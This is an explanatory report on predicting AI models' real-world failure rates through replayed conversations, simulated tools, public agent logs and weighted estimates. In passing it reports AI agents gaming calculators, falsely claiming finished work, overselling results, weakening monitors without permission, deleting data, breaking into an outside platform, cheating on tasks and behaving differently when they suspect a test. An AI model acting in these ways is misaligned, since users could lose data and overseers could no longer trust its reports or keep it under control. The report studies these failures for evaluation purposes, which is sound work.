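The simulation's forecast was better than the hard-prompt estimate for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content that had a hard-prompt test. The registered analysis gave *p* = 0.006. Williams and colleagues later found a programming error in the hard-prompt estimates, and correcting it improved those estimates and raised *p* to 0.047. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they no longer consider the result confirmatory, because they found and corrected the error after seeing the outcomes.

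Three earlier models are also very few to fit a line to. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, from which the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The model had apparently learned to respond safely to the selected conversations but not to all the others in which people ask for help with a crime.

A company might be content to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Over three releases, the actual rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

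Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were about extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and each prediction counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The remaining difference comes from predictions about help with violent wrongdoing in two of the three releases. Preferring a method that produces some signal to one that always gives zero is reasonable, but the simulation's advantage on the other subjects is based on very few cases.

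Williams and colleagues also emphasise that the simulation predicted better than the old rates did for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It did better for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. These figures accurately describe what happened, but choosing the cases that changed guarantees that a forecast of no change will be wrong in all of them. Nobody knows before the release which cases those will be, so a company can't use the simulation only where it works well.

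The search for new kinds of misbehaviour succeeded once. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the auditor would have found it in a simulation before that model's release. It was the only significant new form of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic in the period, but it was not hard to find because it was also the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the deployments. The auditor found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

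### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the product. Williams and colleagues could separate the two because they also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own conversations, which leaves only the difference in the environment. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two factors:

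*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The first factor is the prefix error and the second is the environment error. These errors can cancel. If the old prefixes make a failure look twice as common as it will be and the simulated environment makes it look half as common, the forecast will be correct only by coincidence.

The environment caused most of the large errors. The prefix error never exceeded a factor of about 2.5, but the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the product's, which they have since corrected. They consider it good news that the environment was the larger source of error, because a simulation is easier to improve than user behavior is to predict.

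A company can also measure the environment error before a release by having the current model reply to prefixes of its own logged conversations and comparing the resulting failure rate with the known one. The error may still be different for the new model, for instance if it uses a tool that the current model rarely uses and the simulation handles badly.

The failure rate that the forecast is meant to predict also changes while a model is in service. For the median kind of failure, the rate varied more during service than it changed at the next release, but for roughly the quarter of kinds with the largest variation, the changes between models were larger. The outcomes for GPT-5.4 came from only two weeks, beginning a week after its release, so a forecast that matched them could be noticeably wrong by the summer even if the model didn't change.

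### Use in later system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. The cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 included early forecasts from replayed conversations, and in the GPT-5.5 card OpenAI cautioned that the traffic and its processing of that traffic change over time. By the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI considered the method better validated and gave it more prominence, but it ran the simulation only for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

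In that card, OpenAI compares two simulations with each other rather than one simulation with real traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both replied to prefixes from GPT-5.5's conversations, so anything unrealistic that affects both models equally cancels out. OpenAI predicted that disallowed content would be about as common as before on average, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among misaligned behaviours, it predicted about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% less concealment of uncertainty.

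OpenAI called a change significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for testing many kinds of failure at once. Up to one in ten of the kinds whose rates do not change will therefore appear to have changed. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, the median environment error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content, which is mostly consistent with noise. For misaligned behaviour it was 1.5-fold, and some of those errors were too large to be noise. A predicted change of 10% is smaller than either of these median errors, so it is credible only if the simulation distorts both models' behaviour in almost exactly the same way.

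OpenAI also reports in the card that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. Improving the method is sensible, but the fifth step is to compare forecasts with real outcomes, and without that comparison a forecast is hard to distinguish from an ordinary test score. OpenAI said it would prioritize such checks in future cards.

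The check for GPT-5.6 Sol was looser. OpenAI simulated its own staff using the model as a coding agent, and the simulation predicted that the model would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 had. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. When staff began to use the model, monitoring found increases of similar size.

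OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to the same setting, with another model simulating the agent's tools. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, counts this small are consistent with a true reduction of about 30% to 70%. In a similar comparison in the card's appendix, GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the same family as Astra, received 42 serious flags on 50,319 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66.

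For disallowed content in ChatGPT, the Astra card again reports results on hard prompts and does not forecast how often the model will produce such content in use. The published simulation therefore covers only OpenAI employees' use of a coding agent, and the company warns that customers' use may differ. Employees presumably delegate different work and can more easily notice when an agent oversteps.

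### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it does in use. The measured failure rate will then be too low, even if the tester chose the inputs well. Replaying logged conversations should reduce this problem, because real people wrote the user messages for their own purposes.

Williams and colleagues used three measures with GPT-5.2. First, a separate copy of the model read each whole transcript and judged whether it came from real use or from a test. Second, a monitor searched the chain of thought for metagaming, which means reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the model. Third, a monitor searched for explicit statements that the model's alignment was under test.

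| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Model states that its alignment is under test | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) |

The traditional tests included mathematics competitions, programming tasks and scenarios written to tempt a model into deception. The copy often recognised these as tests from their format, such as an exam question or a request to produce a file named solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often doing schoolwork or casually trying out the model.

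OpenAI reports that the copy labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, nearly the same rate as for real ones. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. This is much better than tests that the model can nearly always identify. But two of the measures detect only what the model writes in its reasoning, and the first covers only what a copy can tell when asked. None of the three would detect a model that noticed something odd and changed its behaviour without mentioning it.

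The results for agents are less reassuring. OpenAI found that 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's replayed coding runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's included reasoning that suggested the model suspected a test, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation. Still, the rate for Astra, which seemed better behaved than Sol, was nearly 13 times the original rate.

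OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had voiced such a suspicion. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so voiced suspicion does not explain its better result. The company also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated sessions. The models could still have been suspicious without saying so. This is a greater worry with Astra than with earlier models because OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

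### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 conversations from the original WildChat release, which were held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply. The failure rates in these replies differed from the models' real failure rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when replaying recent private conversations.

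WildChat predicted failure rates better than one might expect, given that its conversations were two or three years old and mostly short. About two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat was less useful for comparing models, correctly predicting which of two would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

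Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues withheld it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), an accompanying blog post by two of the same researchers, gives higher figures for what seems to be the same comparison, 3.6-fold with the chain of thought and 4.0-fold without it. Sheahan and Carroll attribute such discrepancies to the additional models in their analysis, which added GPT-5 and the older o3 to the paper's three. Their list of failures also differs slightly. It has 19 kinds instead of 20, and it includes biological risks but leaves out sexual content involving minors and the model's remarks about being tested.

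With this larger set, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies would be compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110. That is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to decide whether a service meets a limit such as the 2.5% in Zhao's billing example.

Replaying WildChat conversations can nevertheless expose a failure that the originals do not contain. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prefixes as in real use, although WildChat's users were talking to older models, years before anyone had seen the behaviour. An outsider with WildChat and a good auditor might therefore have discovered it.

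In principle, the same prefixes allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 of them, and the resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit. But they had real failure rates only for OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues note that WildChat may predict OpenAI's failure rates unusually well because its conversations came from older versions of ChatGPT, and they encourage other companies to check its predictions against their own traffic.

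Predictions from WildChat were worst for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including false claims of finished work and invented tool results. They report that errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. That figure can't be a simple average of the same factors that gave 3.6, because six of the eight misaligned behaviours in their list belong to this group and no factor is below 1, so the average over all eight would have to be at least 28. A few very large errors may have produced the 37, so its exact size means little. It is still plausible that errors were larger for this group, because these failures depend on files, searches and long sequences of actions, which few conversations from 2023 contain.

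## Can the inputs of agents that use tools be sampled?

A replayed chat needs only one new reply from the model, but an agent may take dozens of actions before it answers its user. The log contains results only for the actions the original agent took, so a new agent that acts differently soon needs a result that nobody recorded.

### Where a replay leaves the record

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a billing program that fails on 29 February. The old agent did this in four steps. The new agent starts the same way but then looks for the mistake elsewhere too.

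| Step | Old agent, as logged | New agent | Where the new agent's result could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the billing code | Opens the billing code | The log |
| 2 | Runs the tests, one of which fails | Searches the project for other date calculations | A copy of the project as it was that day |
| 3 | Corrects one line | Looks up affected invoices in the customer database | The live database, which has changed since |
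| 4 | Runs the tests again, and all pass | Runs a script that corrects those invoices | Nowhere safe, because the script would alter real invoices |

The tester could keep only the replays in which the new agent takes every recorded action, but there would be few of them. Williams and colleagues note that an agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls. An agent that took the recorded action 99% of the time would have a 13% chance of matching the record over 200 calls. The remaining sessions would also be those in which the new agent behaves most like the old one, so the tester would miss the changes the test was meant to find.

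Giving the new agent access to the live systems is no better, because an unreleased model might leak data or damage something during the test. Those are among the harms the tester is trying to forecast.

### Simulating the tools

OpenAI has a second language model write the tool results, so that the new agent never touches a live system. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator four aids:

1. The original session. If the new agent repeats a recorded command, the simulator can return the recorded result, and it can adapt that result for a similar command.
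2. A copy of the code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run commands in this copy if they don't need a network or anything else outside it.
3. A searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions, which contains examples of what a given tool usually returns.
4. Read-only access to network services, with which the simulator can find out what a request would probably have returned.

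In the billing example, the original session covers step 1 and the copy of the code covers step 2. Read-only access to today's invoices might give an approximate answer for step 3. For step 4, the simulator has to predict what the script would have printed, and that prediction determines what the agent does next.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions. In the replays, GPT-5.5 took its place and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To test how realistic the replays were, the researchers gave a GPT-5.4 judge the shared beginning of a session, followed by the real and simulated endings in random order, and asked it to pick the real one.

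Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits added up. The judge was hard to fool because Williams and colleagues had agents alternately improve its instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds.

The sample came only from sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, because the second aid depends on that state. It therefore did not represent all of the employees' work with Codex. Sessions spent mostly on outside services, such as servers or shared documents, may be rarer in that subset, and they are where the simulator's output would depend most on guesswork.

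### What parity says about failure rates

Even if a judge can't tell real endings from simulated ones, the agent may still fail more often in one setting than in the other. Suppose an agent deletes someone's data in one real session in 1,000 and never does so in simulation. Even a judge given this fact could use it in only one of every 1,000 pairs of real and simulated endings. If it guessed on the rest, it would mistake the simulated ending for the real one in 49.95% of pairs, which no test of ordinary size could distinguish from 50%.

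The experiment contains a hint of this problem. The two endings came from different models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories in its pre-release testing. The judge still performed at chance, so it apparently could not use the difference in conduct, presumably because misconduct was rare in both.

An average near 50% can also hide errors in opposite directions, since the judge might spot nearly every simulated database session but be fooled by most simulated file searches. A low score, though, doesn't necessarily mean that the failure rate is wrong. A simulator that prints dates in an odd format would be easy to catch, but the format might not affect what the agent does.

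Tool errors are more likely to matter. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. This is one reason to give the simulator the original session, including its broken connections and unavailable services. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of sessions in which a tool breaks and in 0.1% of the rest, and a tool breaks in one session in ten. Its real failure rate is 0.29%. In a simulation where the tools always work, the rate would be 0.1%, about a third of the real rate, even though the transcripts might look natural.

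Comparing the rates themselves is therefore better evidence than the judge's score. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, the rates of misalignment matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This is encouraging, but it was the easiest case for the simulator, because a model replaying its own sessions will often repeat the recorded commands. Williams and colleagues say that the original session is less useful when a new model takes a substantially different path. OpenAI's later check of its coding-agent forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was a harder but less precise test.

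A single replay of a session is also only one sample of the model's behavior. OpenAI replayed situations in which a model built for very long tasks had taken misaligned actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) cautions that the model would not necessarily repeat an action each time, because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction was imperfect. To estimate the probability of failure in one situation, a tester has to replay it many times.

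OpenAI still uses the method. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists deployment simulation beside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Public records of agents at work

Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's sessions, but some programmers publish their own. The largest such collection with complete records of tool use is probably *SWE-chat*. It contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). That is about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session. The developers had installed a tool that saves each session next to the code it produced.

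Users asked the agent to write new code in only 12.1% of the prompts. They asked it to explain existing code or behaviour in 18.2%, to help with Git (the program that tracks versions of the code) in 12.6%, and to debug in 12.1%. Nearly a third of the prompts fitted none of the categories.

An agent's permissions matter as much as what its user wants, since an agent can only delete a database that it can access. More than 45% of the tool calls in SWE-chat were shell commands, which can do nearly anything that the user's account permits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed at least one task to another agent in 48% of sessions.

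In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask its user for clarification in about 3% of turns. Anthropic's own 2026 study of agent autonomy, by McCain and colleagues, found a much higher share, even though Baumann and colleagues had restricted this comparison to Claude Code to match that study. The two sources' results were closer on how long the agent works unattended. The median turn in SWE-chat took about 20 seconds, and one turn in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. Two sets of records of the same product can therefore agree on one aspect of its use but not another.

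But users interrupted Claude Code or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. About half of what they typed was therefore a reaction to what Claude Code had done, and would be different with another agent.

The way people work with agents is changing quickly too. Baumann and colleagues count a session as "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer kept. The share of these sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

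SWE-chat covers early adopters who work on public projects and agreed to publish their sessions. It may also miss sessions that went badly, if developers gave up before saving anything. Baumann and colleagues had a model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If 30% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and would have scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 51.2.

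*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers exported with another tool, SpecStory, and left in public projects. The two collections have no projects in common, so results from one can be checked against the other, but both cover only programming. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) looked for a comparable record of other work and rejected one candidate because it contained only actions and screen coordinates, with no text written by the agent. Public data on agents that book travel or handle a company's invoices would be much more useful for defining an input distribution than another few thousand coding sessions.

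### A twentyfold difference in failure rates

In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The paper compared SWE-chat with the coding sessions of Transluce's own staff, looking for two kinds of misconduct. In overselling, the agent presents its work to the user as better than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a check or review without permission. Misconduct counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into live use.

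| Severe misconduct | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one example of overselling, an agent asked its user 16 questions through a broken tool that returned an empty answer each time. The agent then wrote down specific decisions the user had supposedly made and saved them for other agents to follow. A simulator that supplied sensible answers would not have produced this failure.

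Chance can't explain the difference between the two groups. At SWE-chat's rate of 1.9%, Transluce's own sessions would have contained about 70 severe cases of monitor evasion, but the rounded figure is consistent with at most one. The 1.9% is less certain than 4,990 sessions would suggest, because sessions from the same project are not independent, and an earlier SWE-chat release of roughly the size Transluce used had about 29 sessions per project. The gap is still far too large for this to matter much.

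Differences between users could explain the gap in overselling, since people who study misbehaving agents for a living probably give clearer instructions and stop an agent sooner. SWE-chat provides some evidence that working habits matter. Baumann and colleagues used an automatic scanner to count security flaws in newly added code, and found that vibe coding introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote code. If misconduct varied with working habits to the same degree, switching from one habit to the other would change the rate about threefold. The observed difference in overselling is closer to twentyfold, so something else would have to contribute.

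The models may also have differed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* counted 15 model versions in the earlier release of SWE-chat, and Transluce's staff may have used newer ones on average. Transluce broke its results down by model but warns against comparing them, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

Tasks could greatly affect how many cases count as severe, because some kinds of severe misbehavior are possible only in certain projects. An agent can't send unreviewed code into live use if the project has no live users, and it can't evade review if the project has no review process. A group that mostly writes analysis scripts would have fewer severe cases than one that runs a web service, even if their agents were equally dishonest. Because the rates are per session, longer sessions could also raise them by giving agents more opportunities to misbehave.

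The published rates can't separate these explanations. Suppose half of the SWE-chat sessions used an old model that evaded monitoring in 3.7% of sessions, and the other half used a new one that did so in 0.1%. The average would be 1.9%, and a group that used only the new model would see 0.1%. The same numbers would result if the model made no difference and the 3.7% came from projects in which agents could deploy code. SWE-chat's developers could solve the problem by changing models in the first case, but not in the second, where a new model wouldn't help. To find out which is true, somebody would have to run the same model on both groups' tasks, or replay both groups' sessions with it.

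Both sets of rates also depend on a language model's judgments of the transcripts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail cases and compared such a judge with a check of the final database. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when rerun on the same case, but agreed with the database check only 56.2% of the time. It passed at least 10 of the 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple rule that compared expected changes with actual ones caught all 11. Transluce used a different judge with much more detailed instructions and focused on avoiding false positives, so the severe cases it found are probably genuine, but it may have missed others.

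### Situations that no log contains

A more capable agent can encounter situations that are missing from the logs of earlier agents. During limited internal use, OpenAI's model for very long tasks did things that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access while it wrote new evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No earlier log contained this situation, and replaying weaker agents' sessions would be unlikely to produce it, because the simulator would have to generate the systems that the agents attacked.

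Testers can write scenarios for such cases instead, but they then have to know whether an agent behaves in a written scenario as it would in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied this at OpenAI with long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. They compared the agent's success in evaluations with its success when similar decisions came up in real use.

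All six models did worse in the evaluations, although one would expect agents to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. This could happen if, for instance, an agent mistakes a blocked folder for a test of its ingenuity and finds a way around the block, when the testers wanted it to stop and ask.

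Six models are too few to establish such a pattern, and a written scenario may be harder than the real decisions matched with it. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. This is better evidence that beliefs about the objective affect behaviour, though it doesn't establish how much of the original gap those beliefs caused.

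A quick experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) fits this account. On a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice describes the result as very tentative and reads it as a response to being told about a test. But Fable 5.2 could also learn from the line what the test measures, so it may have been responding to the objective.

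An evaluation can therefore overstate or understate how well an agent behaves in real use, and a tester can't correct for this by assuming that agents always behave better when watched. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behavior in tests and in real use, which might allow it to adjust its results. But measuring the gap requires comparable decisions from real use, and testers most need written scenarios for situations that have not yet come up in real use.

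## Can task lists and user populations replace logs?

Outsiders rarely have a company's logs, and the company has none for a product it hasn't launched. A tester without logs can build an input distribution by dividing use into categories and assuming a share of use for each, then test the model in each category and weight the results by those shares. Survey statisticians call this stratified estimation. Researchers publish many lists of categories and test questions, but the shares are harder to find.

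### The weighted estimate

Let *Wₕ* be the share of demands in category *h*. Suppose the tester runs *nₕ* independent demands from that category and the model fails on a proportion *fₕ* of them. Then

estimated failure rate = Σ *Wₕ* · *fₕ*

variance of the estimate = Σ *Wₕ*² · *fₕ*(1 − *fₕ*)/*nₕ*

Here is an invented example with 1,000 tests in each category.

| Category | Assumed share of use | Failure rate in the tests |
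|---|---|---|
| Writing | 50% | 1% |
| Looking things up | 45% | 2% |
| Health questions | 5% | 20% |

The estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 0.26 percentage points. But if health questions actually make up 10% of use and writing 45%, the failure rate is 3.35%, more than three standard errors higher. The standard error doesn't account for errors in the shares because the variance formula takes them as known.

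Wrong shares affect the estimate of the overall failure rate less when the categories have similar failure rates. If the model failed on 2% of demands in every category, any set of shares would give an overall rate of 2%.

### Occupational tasks

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists the tasks that make up each job and includes ratings of how often workers do them. These ratings describe people's work rather than what they ask an AI to do, so they aren't a ready-made operational profile.

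OpenAI's researchers used O\*NET to build *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. O\*NET's frequency ratings helped them decide which occupations were mostly digital, but did not determine how many tasks each one got. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation and the public set has five, so each occupation counts equally in an average over tasks, however many people work in it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, again without weighting them by GDP.

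Anthropic's Economic Index has used O\*NET differently. It matches Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks, so O\*NET supplies only the categories and the shares come from logs. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) reports exposure scores from the index for 756 occupations, with a median of zero and only 67 occupations above 0.30. A tester who weighted occupations by employment would therefore give a lot of weight to jobs in which people hardly use Claude. An occupational list also doesn't cover the large majority of ChatGPT messages, which are unrelated to work.

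### Hazards and benchmark collections

Safety benchmarks usually sort their prompts by hazard. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, and specialised advice such as medical advice. Benchmark developers decide how many prompts each category gets, and those numbers don't measure how often users make such requests.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of prompts in 12 categories, and a model fails on 12% of the advice prompts and on none of the others. Its average failure rate is 1%. If 90% of real requests in these categories are for advice, the model fails on 10.8% of those requests overall. To get a failure rate per message, the tester would also need to know what share of all messages fall in these categories.

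Equal weights make sense if the aim is to check that no hazard has been forgotten. A company could weight hazards by severity, but the total would then measure expected harm rather than how often the model fails.

A third approach is to pool many existing benchmarks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which provide 7.6% of US jobs. Management made up 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work 0.3%, although most work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues think researchers favour tasks that are easy to specify and check, so the shares in the pool mainly reflect convenience.

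A tester can correct for this by giving each legal example more weight. But only about 58 of the 19,179 examples (0.3%) are legal. If the model failed on 20% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on legal work would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

Reweighting can't help with activities that have no tests. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities and found tests for only 24. The other 17 are physical and managerial. A chat assistant won't do physical work, but people do ask it for help with managerial problems, such as how to handle a difficult employee.

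### From people to inputs

A tester can also start with the users. A survey can establish how many of them are students, nurses or pensioners, and statisticians can reweight it just as they would a log with too few older users. The corrected survey describes people, however, and a failure rate is about demands. If *s*ᵤ is the share of all demands that come from group *u*, then

*P*(*d*) = Σ *s*ᵤ · *P*ᵤ(*d*), summed over groups

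A group's share of demands can differ greatly from its share of users. If pensioners are 20% of users but send 5 messages a week while everyone else sends 45, they account for under 3% of messages. Researchers can survey users about how often they use an assistant and what for, but users probably don't remember this very accurately.

Groups may also disagree about what counts as a failure. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated their own conversations with 21 language models. Zhao cites it as evidence that preferences and judgements vary across people and cultures. A blunt answer about religion might satisfy one user and offend another, so *F*, like *P*, can depend on the group. Zhao therefore wants testers to specify who uses the service and who judges its replies, since these may be different populations.

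### Simulated users

A tester can know who the users are without knowing what they will type. Many researchers now have a language model play the user, and several recent studies have compared these simulated users with people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated customers on 165 airline and retail cases from τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps a customer and has to leave the company's database in the correct state. The customers were played by 451 people and by 31 language models, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A tester who relied on the most favourable simulator would measure a failure rate of 22%, when the rate with people was 36%.

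The simulated customers were easier to help than real ones. They were more polite and tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might say only that they wanted to return something. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini that took these differences into account, but the model's overall similarity to people fell.

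*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in ordinary chats. The study took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation. Six simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102, and the seventh, which was trained on WildChat, averaged 90. Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback. Part of that difference may be due to the assistant, since the simulators all talked to GPT-4o-mini and the real users had talked to other models, some of them weaker.

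Automatic realism scores can miss all this. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model scored the quality of user behaviour higher for simulated users (0.851) than for the reference dialogues (0.772), partly because the simulated conversations were longer.

Simulated users can also make an agent's success rate look too low or too high. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, grouped retail cases from τ-bench by how often an agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States on cases where it had always failed in simulation. On cases where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs (60%), it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the first gap may be due to chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the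 time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second gap.

The best results for simulators come from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which gave each simulated user a detailed profile of one real person's knowledge and writing style. This raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics tutoring, and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. A high rank correlation is useful for choosing between assistants, but a simulator could rank every assistant correctly and still produce failure rates half the true ones. *SimulatorArena* also took the profiles from the same conversations it was simulating, so a tester without records of real conversations could not use the method as it stands.

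In all these comparisons, the simulated users were given their tasks. Such users can help a tester estimate how people word a request and react to a reply, but not how often people make that request. A language model could also generate the tasks, but their frequencies would then be guesses.

### HIP-LLM

Even with good categories and shares, a tester may have very few tests in some categories. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) address this in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Their method, HIP-LLM, divides use into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python. It then works upwards:

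1. In subdomain *j* of domain *i*, the model succeeds on *C* of *N* tests. Its unknown success probability θᵢⱼ has a Beta distribution with mean μᵢ and strength νᵢ, which are the same for every subdomain in the domain.
2. The domain's success probability is *pᵢ* = Σ Ωᵢⱼ · θᵢⱼ, where Ωᵢⱼ is the subdomain's share of use within the domain.
3. The whole model's success probability is Σ *Wᵢ* · *pᵢ*, where *Wᵢ* is the domain's share of all use.

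Because subdomains in the same domain share μ and ν, the test results for each one affect the estimates for the others. For given values of μ and ν, the estimate for a subdomain with *C* successes in *N* tests is (*C* + μν)/(*N* + ν). If μ is 80% and ν is 50, a subdomain with 9 successes in 10 tests gets an estimate of 82%, close to the domain's mean. With 900 successes in 1,000 tests, it gets 89.5%, close to its own results. Results in one domain don't affect estimates in another, on the assumption that a model's mistakes in law reveal little about its coding.

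The assessor must also state what they believed about μ and ν before testing. In HIP-LLM, μ has a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and ν has a Gamma distribution with parameters *c* and *d*. The assessor gives a range for each parameter instead of a single value. The program repeats the calculation for many combinations of these values and reports the lowest and highest results.

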